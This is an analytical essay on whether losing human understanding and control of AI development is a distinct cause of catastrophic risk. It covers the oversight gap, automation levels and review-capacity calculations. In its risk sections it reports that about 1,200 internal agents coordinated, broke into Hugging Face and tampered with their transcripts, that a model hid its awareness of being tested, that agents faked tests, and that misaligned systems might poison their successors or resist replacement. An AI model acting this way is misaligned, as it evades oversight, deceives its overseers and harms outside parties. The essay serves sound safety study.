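# Does Losing Human Supervision of AI Development Add to Catastrophic Risk?

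## What supervising AI development involves

Human supervision of AI development, which many writers call human oversight, means that people understand how their organisation makes a new AI system and use that understanding to control the process. For most of the field's history, people did all the work themselves, so whoever wrote a piece of code or ran an experiment knew more or less what was in it. That has changed at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, several of which now report that AI writes most of their new code.

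Some researchers argue that when people stop understanding and checking AI development, that loss itself raises the chance of a catastrophe. Skeptics answer that supervision remains feasible, or that the danger comes instead from the speed of progress or from misaligned models, which pursue aims or follow habits their developers did not intend. Both sides need to explain what supervision involves in a working laboratory and where in the work it could be lost.

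In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones. He called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would thus learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. The process by which AI systems build more capable successors, which build the next in turn, is now called recursive self-improvement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists and governance experts, addressed it in Beijing in March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the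 Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forbids any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. It does not mention human understanding as a requirement.

### From research idea to release

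Developing a frontier model involves a long cycle of experiments, followed by a large training run, testing and release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research part into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

An idea might be a new way to filter training text, or a guess at why a model fails at a certain kind of problem. A company has more ideas than it can test, so people choose which to pursue, and those choices determine what the next model will be good at and how much effort goes into safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, lists choosing which ideas to pursue, knowing which results to trust, and recognizing when an approach is a dead end among the things that people still do better than the company's model Claude. AI has begun to help with choosing ideas,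 though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts.

Designing an experiment means writing code, assembling data and choosing a measure of success. Someone has to check that the code implements the idea correctly and that a good score could not have another cause, such as test questions accidentally included in the training data.

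Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting the program. A large one occupies many machines, and people watch it for signs of failure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list the tasks done at a frontier AI company, includes a subcategory for this work, which covers monitoring runs, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the run back to normal. Much of this work relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions, and a person decides whether an odd reading is noise or a reason to stop the run.

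People then analyse the results, judging whether an improvement is real or due to chance and whether it will hold at a larger scale. Their conclusions shape what the organisation believes, and the next round of ideas builds on them, so a mistake in the analysis carries over into later work.

Periodically, a company combines the changes that survived and commits to training a new model. People decide its size, its data and the behaviour that training will reward. Chan and colleagues count the decision to launch such a training run as high-stakes, along with setting the research agenda and deploying the finished system. Testing covers both what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including whether it will deceive its users or sabotage a task. People have to judge how far to trust the scores, because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their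 behaviour. Finally, people decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

### Understanding, control and the oversight gap

Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an actor has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs it wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. This makes oversight a matter of degree, and it requires both understanding and control guided by that understanding. A person who can stop a training run but has no idea when to stop it has little oversight, as does a person who follows every detail but can't change anything.

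Three quantities follow from the definition. Oversight demand is how much supervision the development process needs. Oversight capacity is how much an organisation could carry out, given its expertise, its staff time and its monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the demand minus the supervision that the organisation actually achieves:

gap = demand − oversight achieved

Capacity does not appear in that line. It comes in when one splits the gap in two:

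gap = (demand − capacity) + (capacity − oversight achieved)

The first bracket is supervision that the organisation could not have provided. The second is supervision that it could have provided and did not.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A change to a company's training code needs 100 hours of expert review, and the company's engineers have 80 hours available. Because a rival is about to launch, a manager approves the change after an automated check, and the engineers spend only ten hours skimming it. The company is short of capacity by 20 hours, but the gap between the review needed and the review done is 90 hours. Hiring more reviewers would raise capacity without narrowing that gap. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as reasons why an organisation might forgo oversight it could provide. Individuals already do something similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks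 from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who presumably can still read raw code but writes that he barely looks at it anymore.

The example uses hours for convenience, since supervision has no agreed unit. Companies and the public may also disagree about how much supervision is worth the money and lost speed, so Chan and colleagues analyse changes in demand for supervision rather than the absolute level of demand.

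Research automation, the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, can widen or narrow the gap. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers have more time to supervise, although they may spend it making models more capable, which increases the need for supervision. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept. The agents may also eventually make fewer errors than people. But they produce more code and run more experiments per hour, and each decision carries higher stakes when progress is fast. Researchers who no longer work with the code themselves can also lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

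### How much the AI does, and what remains for people

The size of AI's role varies by task. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who compiled the task list for Epoch AI, rate each of its more than sixty entries from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works much as before |
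| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and stitches the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course, approves outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

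Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. They apply to individual tasks, so a company may be at level 4 for fixing bugs and level 1 for deciding what to train next. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own reporting. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company placed 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5, where a system would find a problem, decide how to solve it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved.

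The important change for supervision comes between levels 2 and 4, where the human goes from someone who "reviews everything" to someone who approves outputs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of level 4 does not require the human to understand the work. Level 4 can include both an engineer who has traced every line of a change and one who has glanced at a row of passed tests. Because the scale measures how people and AI divide the labour, it is a poor guide to how much oversight anyone achieves, and a rise from 3 to 4 does not by itself show that supervision has fallen.

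### Where approval stops being supervision

An engineer who approves code she has not read is formally in charge and has real power, since the change cannot go ahead without her. But her control is uninformed, so under the definition she supervises very little. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and argue that a company has to maintain human comprehension to honour the 2024 red line in earnest.

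That is a little too strong as a general rule. Programmers routinely approve software without reading the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it, which is reasonable because compiler bugs are rare. Chan and colleagues use this comparison, noting that higher-level programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. An AI agent, however, may misunderstand the request or fake the tests that should have exposed the misunderstanding, and an engineer who never reads the code will not find out. How much she must read depends on how reliable the agent is, and she needs some evidence of its reliability that does not come from the agent. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for audits offers a more practical standard, which is whether the people responsible could explain the work to an independent examiner without AI help. They would expect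 a thorough grasp of the design and of what the code does, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the industry as a whole does not understand.

A manager who reads one AI's summary of another AI's work is somewhat better placed, because she learns about the process and can act on what she learns. But if the summary leaves out a failed experiment, she can't tell that from reading it. She supervises the work itself only if she has another way to learn the facts, such as regularly opening the raw logs for a sample of the work, or having a colleague who does.

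Such arrangements are already common. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 455* that developers increasingly have AI write code, write the tests for it and check it. Mint reports that software at Anthropic reviews the past activity of AI agents, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most pressing to people. The company relies on the software to have sorted the rest correctly, which people can check only by reading some of the transcripts it did not pass on.

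A director who sets goals and sees only results controls the aims and can cancel the project, but she cannot see the process, which is what oversight in this sense requires. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 came close to this arrangement. People chose the problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric, while AI agents designed every experiment. The agents scored very well, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a limit that the score alone would not have shown.

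Directors of large organisations have always worked like this, and it was tolerable because people further down understood the parts. Bodkin and colleagues therefore set a collective standard, under which no single person has to answer for everything as long as some responsible human understands each key aspect. If the engineers between a director and the work understand it, the organisation has the oversight that she personally lacks, but if there are only AI agents between them, nobody has it. The report she receives may look the same in both cases.

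### Products, governments and models in internal use

Supervising development is different from supervising a released product. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program oversees it in this way, and she can do so well without knowing anything about how it was developed.

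Governments and other outsiders can also scrutinize AI development. The IDAIS statement called for states to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that regulators could see the most advanced systems within their borders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Outside scrutiny can push a company to do reviews it would otherwise skip, but it is a weak substitute for understanding inside the company, because an inspector can learn from staff only what the staff know.

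Supervision of development needs separate treatment mainly because of internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in its own work, often before any public release. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before public deployment, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public could not yet use. A model that can edit a company's code and run programs on its machines can do damage as soon as the company starts using it. It can also do slower damage by introducing a flaw into the code or data used to build its successor. If anyone detects the flaw, the company may have to retrain the successor to remove it. Rules that take effect at public release come too late to prevent either kind of harm.

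Outsiders cannot easily tell how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Most of the researchers consulted in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* put the lead at one release, because a company that hid its best work would lose the market's confidence in its technical edge. Even a lead of one release gives an unreleased model time to work on the next one, and during that time only the company's staff and anyone the company has let in can supervise it.

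## What would make lost supervision a distinct cause of catastrophe

Advocates hold that the loss of supervision by a company's own staff over its AI development is a distinct cause of catastrophic risk. This claim can mean at least four things, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Four senses of "distinct"

Lost supervision would be a distinct cause of catastrophe if it could bring one about by itself. Anyone who claims this has to describe how a catastrophe could happen because people no longer understood or directed AI development, even if the models had the aims their developers intended, nobody misused them and progress kept to an ordinary pace.

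Lost supervision would be a multiplier if it made other dangers more frequent or more harmful. That would require flaws to spread when nobody checks the work, perhaps because a flawed model writes its successor's training data or because staff lose the skill to repair the flaws they find.

As a missing safeguard, lost supervision would let more of the existing dangers through without changing them. This is true only if people now catch dangerous flaws that nothing else would catch if they stopped.

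Lost supervision could also be a symptom of whatever causes the catastrophe. Haste, for example, might erode supervision and separately do the damage. When a company rushes out a model its staff already know is dangerous, the haste does the damage, because the staff would have learned nothing new by understanding the model better. If lost supervision is only a symptom, restoring it while the haste continued would not change the risk.

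A rough formula keeps the senses apart:

risk ≈ A + H × (1 − c) × D

In the formula, H is the number of dangerous flaws that arise in a year, and c is the share of them that people catch. D, assumed to be small, is the chance that a missed flaw ends in catastrophe. A is the chance that a lack of supervision leads to catastrophe with no flaw involved. Lost supervision is a standalone hazard if it raises A, a missing safeguard if it lowers c, and a multiplier if it raises H or D. If it is only a symptom of haste, then haste raises H or D, and people were already catching too few flaws for the loss of supervision to matter.

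Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 dangerous flaws arise each year, that people catch 18 of them, and that each missed flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The annual risk is then about 0.2%. If people stop checking, all 20 flaws get through and the risk rises to 2%, even though the AI is no worse. If the unchecked flaws also produce 20 more, the risk is 4%. In this example, losing the safeguard raises the risk tenfold and the additional flaws double it, so "only a missing safeguard" would be a poor reason to dismiss the problem. The fall in c may also be sudden. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lin and co-authors (2026), who propose that oversight becomes empty when understanding falls below a threshold.

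Some sources support the view that haste causes the loss of supervision. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate their work as rapidly as they can, even if the companies dislike the effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. But lost supervision can still add to the harm even if haste produces it. If a lorry driver in a hurry skips brake maintenance and the lorry then fails to stop, the faulty brakes are a cause of the crash, even though haste led him to neglect them. A skeptic who considers lost supervision merely a symptom of haste has to show that, at a given pace of development, supervision makes no difference to the risk.

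### Varying only the supervision

Suppose two companies start with the same model, automate the same share of their research and release successors on the same schedule. At one, some responsible person understands each important part of the work and can stop it, while at the other, staff approve the agents' work without reading it. Any difference in how often such companies lead to catastrophe is the effect of supervision.

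The comparison is hard to set up. Careful review takes time, so the supervised company can keep the same pace only if it has more reviewers or better tools. The comparison can hold fixed the aims of the model that does the work today, but supervision helps determine its successor's aims. Also fixing the aims of every later model would exclude one of the main ways supervision could matter.

| Case | Sense of "distinct" that survives |
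|---|---|
| Aligned model, supervised development | None, as this is the baseline |
| Misaligned model, supervised development | None, as misalignment is dangerous anyway |
| Misaligned model, unsupervised development | Missing safeguard; also multiplier, if flaws reach the successor |
| Aligned model, unsupervised development | Missing safeguard against honest mistakes; standalone hazard only on a broad view of catastrophe |
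| Slow, unsupervised development | Missing safeguard and a weaker multiplier; not a symptom of haste |
| Fast, supervised development | Symptom, for the harms that speed would cause anyway |

The baseline is only a starting point for measuring added risk. It already includes some risk, because criminals can misuse a well-made product and careful people make mistakes.

Even the supervised company is in danger from a misaligned model, because people may not find what is wrong. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reports that when Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal activity found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it had recognised the test, while its written output mentioned this in only about 1%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have missed most of these cases. Supervision can still help with current systems, because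 a careful reader has a fair chance of finding some misaligned output, such as incomplete implementations and faked tests. Bodkin and colleagues list both among the kinds that people are less likely to identify if they do not know what the AI produced. If a misaligned model could hide everything that mattered, the supervised company would fare no better than the unsupervised one, and lost supervision would not be a distinct cause of catastrophe.

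Without the reviewers, every flaw that they would have caught goes through, and losing supervision adds risk as a missing safeguard to exactly that extent. It also multiplies risk if flaws pass from one model to the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems, and that misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors. Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

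They also point to a recent incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, each assigned to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated with one another, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is good evidence that agents inside a company can act far outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence about the effect of supervision, because nobody ran the same agents under closer supervision for comparison.

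The hard case for advocates is an aligned model developing AI unsupervised, because only there might lost supervision do harm by itself. Some of the possible harm comes from ordinary errors. Bodkin and colleagues mention agents that misunderstand a request and people who specify a requirement badly because they leave out the context. Suppose that a researcher asks an aligned agent to make the next model complete more of its tasks, and forgets that the company's scoring counts a refusal as a failure. The agent does as she asked, and the successor refuses fewer dangerous requests. A colleague who followed the work could have spotted this. Supervision is therefore still useful when the model doing the work is aligned, since that model can produce a less safe successor without having bad aims. But the harm comes from the mistaken request, so lost supervision is still a missing safeguard here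 rather than a distinct cause.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a purer candidate, passive loss of control, in which no system resists anyone but people delegate important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both this and the active kind as loss of control, which by its definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. An aligned system would presumably hand control back to anyone entitled to ask for it, which looks like a clear path, but only while someone understands enough to know when to ask. Lost supervision is a standalone hazard if that knowledge has gone for good and if one regards humanity's permanent inability to direct its own technology as a catastrophe even when the technology serves it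 well. Many people would reject the second condition, and without it there is very little reason to call lost supervision a standalone hazard.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, one that also applies to aligned models. If a company needs far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people under few internal or external checks. These people might understand the work perfectly well, but society would lose oversight of it, and the hazard is what they might choose to do.

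A company that developed AI without human supervision would have trouble telling whether its model was aligned, because its staff would see good results and steady approvals either way. A director who gives up supervision today therefore accepts an unknown risk that the model is misaligned, and loses much of the evidence she could have used to estimate that risk.

People could easily stop understanding AI progress even if it went no faster than it did a few years ago. Lermen, drawing on earlier research into automation, notes that people tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of output turn out to be fine. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that a company may cut the number of researchers, and that AI might produce results in mathematics too novel for people to follow. None of these depends on a race, so haste cannot be the only cause of lost supervision. A slower pace does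 weaken the multiplier, because each model spends longer in use before it builds the next, which gives bad behaviour more time to show and the company time to retrain. But a flaw that has no visible effect in ordinary use would be just as hard to see after three years as after three months.

Suppose instead that development is extremely fast but people understand all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe several dangers that would remain. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A state with a modest military lead could turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Supervision inside the company does little to prevent either problem. When development is both fast and unsupervised, these harms would result from the speed rather than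 the lost supervision, so the skeptics who blame speed are right about this share of the risk.

However, people may not be able to supervise fast development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that time pressure makes people careless, just when each decision has higher stakes. If people can supervise development only below a certain speed, slowing it down can restore supervision, so a policy aimed at one danger would also reduce the other.

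### How published accounts classify the loss

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by four sources. Malicious use is intentional harm. The AI race is a structural source, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents like the one that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Rogue AIs are systems that humans cannot control because the systems are more intelligent than people. Lost supervision has no category of its own. The closest item is ceding control to AI, which the overview lists as a result of the race. Remedies that resemble supervision, such as audits and several layers of defence, appear under organizational risks. In this scheme, lost supervision is mostly a result of competition, not a separate cause or condition. The overview dates from before AI did much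 of the work of developing AI, so the omission is weak evidence against those who now argue that lost supervision is a distinct cause.

Later writers on research automation tend to treat reduced human involvement and rapid gains in capability as separate sources of harm. Toner and colleagues argue that automation reduces people's ability to understand and control development, and separately reduces the time they have to respond. They expect both effects to grow with the degree of automation. On this view, lost supervision is a cause of risk on a par with speed. Its worst consequences still involve misalignment, since several workshop participants stressed a scenario in which AI agents with unwanted goals turn the research process to their own ends. The workshop report calls this scenario more speculative.

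Chan, Padarath and colleagues likewise treat AI progress and the oversight gap as separate effects of automation, though progress can also affect the gap. Separating them is useful in practice because automation could leave staff unable to follow the work at a company whose progress had hardly sped up, a problem that would be missed by anyone measuring only progress.

Chan, Winter and colleagues group the risks into three categories: capabilities that outpace society, loss of oversight and control, and the erosion of checks on power. They describe weaker oversight as "compounding" the problems of rapid progress and as severely increasing the risk that people lose control of highly capable systems. Weaker oversight is therefore a cause of catastrophe, but it acts mainly by increasing other risks.

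Lermen argues that automating AI research creates risks that research by humans does not, for three reasons. Automated researchers produce more than people can oversee. Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Automation also helps capabilities more than it helps alignment, because a company can score a model's programming far more easily than its honesty. Lermen uses the phrase "distinct safety problem" for automation as a whole, which includes lost supervision. The disaster he describes requires both a lack of oversight and explosive progress, after which a misaligned system resists correction and prevents its own replacement. In his account, lost supervision is therefore a contributing cause. His reasons also depend on one another, since any AI that took over the supervising would have to be reliably aligned, and he expects alignment research to lag.

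The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to treating lost supervision as a condition for catastrophe. The severe scenarios it considers require three factors together: AI systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do damage. Weak supervision is not listed separately but belongs with the third factor, which covers a system's permissions and the resources it can reach. The report names AI research as one of the sensitive settings for deployment. Its chapter on loss of control leaves out passive scenarios, and the report discusses similar ones under human autonomy, so the case of a company whose AI is aligned but unsupervised hardly features in its assessment.

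Accounts that deal specifically with research automation treat lost supervision as a distinct cause of catastrophe, while general surveys of AI risk include it under other risks. This is partly due to their scope, since a survey that has to cover bioterrorism and military drones has less reason to discuss who reads the code at an AI company.

### The advocates' argument

The case for treating lost supervision as a serious risk driver comes down to four premises:

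1. Human supervision now catches dangerous flaws in AI development.
2. Research automation will outrun people's ability to supervise it.
3. Flaws that people miss in development can grow into a catastrophe.
4. No adequate substitute for human supervision will be ready in time.

If all four premises are true, losing human supervision raises the probability of a catastrophe. Premises 1, 2 and 4 together describe a missing safeguard, and premise 3 makes the result a catastrophe rather than a lesser harm. Where flaws pass from one model to its successor, premise 3 also supports treating lost supervision as a multiplier. The argument does not depend on lost supervision being a standalone hazard, so advocates can drop that claim.

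If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. But they are not independent, because very rapid progress would make it more likely both that people fall behind and that substitutes arrive too late.

Advocates spend the least effort on premise 1, perhaps because it seems obvious. Reviewers do find mistakes, but there is little public evidence on how many were dangerous, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Without such figures, nobody can quantify c. Skeptics who see misaligned models as the real danger can attack the premise by granting that people catch bugs but denying that they would catch a capable model that hides its aims. On that view, the remedy is better alignment, and reading more code would be largely wasted effort.

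Premise 2 has stronger support. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents working continuously would write about ten thousand times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The skeptics who reject this premise see using AI in research as a mundane extension of existing tools, comparable in Toner and colleagues' account to using spreadsheets instead of paper. Some of them also expect progress to level off. Chan, Winter and colleagues give four respectable reasons for this: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and models need data, some tasks resist automation, and training runs take months. These frictions limit how fast AI improves, but they do not guarantee that people will keep track of what it has already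 produced. The example of the slow unsupervised company shows how people could lose track even if AI improves slowly.

On premise 3, Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw which reaches a trained model may be impossible to detect and costly to remove. Some experts deny that such a flaw could lead to catastrophe because they think AI systems will never have the capabilities to cause one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records this view without endorsing it, and judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked those capabilities. The later break-in at Hugging Face fell well short of a lasting loss of control, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that AI systems will never have them.

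Other skeptics accept that people will fall behind but reject premise 4, because they expect monitoring, much of it automated, to identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Chan, Winter and colleagues reply that reliable supervision by AI is still an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Scalable oversight protocols are methods for supervising systems that may outperform people at a task. According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a frontier company using them in production.

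The transcript of Lermen's talk in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* includes a more hopeful objection from the audience. One questioner said that because far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, help from AI might speed up alignment research more. Another suggested that AI with great mathematical ability might solve theoretical problems on which people have made little progress. Lermen thought this was possible but unlikely. He said that researchers disagree about what alignment even means, and that companies in a race will put most of their computing power into capabilities. His second point, about incentives, is stronger because it would hold even if alignment research were easy to automate.

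Skeptics who think the danger comes from speed can accept all four premises. They can agree that lost supervision raises the risk and still hold that it adds little to the risk from rapid progress alone. They disagree with the advocates about the relative size of the two effects, and the published accounts contain no estimate of either effect with the other held fixed.

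## Whether people can keep up with checking the work

The advocates' second premise is that research automation will outrun people's ability to supervise it. That could happen because there is more to check, or because people become worse at checking.

### What widens and narrows the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, lists ways automation could make checking the work harder or easier. Agents produce work faster than people, so there is more to check. Each item may also need closer scrutiny, because AI could make more mistakes than the people it replaces. The AI may lack the ability to do the work, an attacker may have poisoned its training data, or training may have taught it reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

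Other effects reduce how much of the work people can check. People may struggle to follow AI's results or be slow to notice its errors. A reviewer learns where her colleagues tend to make mistakes, but she has no experience with a new model, and what she learns about it may be out of date when the next one arrives. If a company cuts its research staff, it loses the time they spent reviewing as well as their research, and those who stay lose their hands-on knowledge of the code.

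Researchers can narrow the gap by using the time they save on routine work for supervision, but only up to a point. A researcher who spends 30 hours a week coding and 10 reviewing can at most quadruple her reviewing by handing all the coding to AI, and only if she spends none of the saved time making models more capable. Meanwhile, the number of agents can keep growing for as long as the company can buy more computing power.

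Agents' extensive logs help a reviewer who already suspects a problem. She can trace it through the agent's commands and written reasoning, whereas a human colleague might only half remember what he did. Logs are less useful for finding a problem that nobody suspects, because somebody has to read them first.

AI could also come to make fewer errors than people. If each code change is an eighth as likely to have a flaw, eight times as many changes contain the same number of flaws. Apart from AI reviewers, this is the only effect on the list that could keep pace with rising output, so how often AI makes serious mistakes matters a great deal to the skeptic's case that people can keep up.

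### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose a team merges 1,000 code changes a week and has enough reviewers to check 400 of them. Suppose also that one change in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer who checks a flawed change catches the flaw 70% of the time. On average, one serious flaw arises each week, and there is a 40% chance that someone reviews it. Review therefore stops an average of 0.28 serious flaws a week, and 0.72 get through.

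Output then rises eightfold, with the same reviewers. They still check 400 changes, which is now 5% of the total. Eight flaws arise each week, review stops 0.28 of them as before, and about 7.7 slip through. In general,

flaws that slip through = p × (N − R × d)

where N is the number of changes, R the number that people review, p the chance that a change has a serious flaw, and d the chance that a review catches it. Review takes away a fixed amount, R × d, however large N becomes.

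| Case | Share reviewed | Flaws arising per week | Caught | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes a week | 40% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8,000 changes, same reviewers | 5% | 8 | 0.28 | 7.72 |
| 8,000 changes, four times the reviewing | 20% | 8 | 1.12 | 6.88 |
| 8,000 changes, same reviewers, who pick changes that contain half of all flaws | 5% | 8 | 2.80 | 5.20 |
| 8,000 changes, same reviewers, one change in 10,000 flawed | 5% | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

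The researcher above could at most quadruple the amount of reviewing, and that does little. Choosing well what to review helps more, and it requires people who know the system well enough to guess where the problems are.

In the second row, the reviewers catch a serious flaw about once a month, as often as before, so they couldn't tell from their own work that ten times as many are getting past them. In the last row, the AI is so reliable that they catch one roughly every eight months. Lermen warns that people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking hard. They would then struggle to notice if a new model made more mistakes than the last.

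The calculation leaves out automated tests, which catch some flaws before any person looks. It also assumes that a busy reviewer is as careful as a relaxed one.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how reviewers respond to such pressure comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

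The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting doubled.

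Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the change. By a rough calculation, the number with no human review grew ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, so the company's engineers did more careful reviewing than before but did not keep up with the growth in pull requests.

Quality held up by the usual measures. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. A skeptic can fairly cite these results as evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less.

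But these rates can stay flat even if the code gets worse. The merge rate depends partly on how strict reviewers are, so if they become more lenient, worse code can be merged at the same rate. A reversal requires someone to notice the problem, which is less likely when fewer people read the code. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and their share of pull requests fell only because total pull requests rose faster. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than new features, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

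The more important limitation for catastrophic risk is that these measures detect rare events poorly. In the illustrative team, serious flaws make up 0.1% of changes both before and after output increases. Even if the team eventually found and reversed every serious flaw, the reversal rate would stay the same while the number of such flaws rose eightfold.

The review figures compare one company with its own past, not with another company that adopted AI and kept its review rules. Some of the decline was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began letting software review and approve certain changes instead of making them wait. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become "the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Such a bottleneck would slow the work down, but people could still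 keep track of it. There were signs of one at this company, where AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developer. Mostly, though, the company let work bypass human review. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim about what companies will choose to do, and a company in a race has more reason than this one to choose speed.

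### Review in open-source AI projects

Frontier companies do not publish their review records. The closest public evidence comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI involvement from traces that some tools leave, such as a signature attached to a change. By the end of the period, AI was involved in at least 17% of pull requests, and the true share may be higher because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

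The share of changes that people reviewed barely moved, at least for ordinary contributors. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests without detected AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

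The drop was steeper for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. Among projects active throughout the period, the rate fell only to around 40%. The accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of their output AI had written, so these figures are evidence about review under heavy volume and only indirect evidence about AI.

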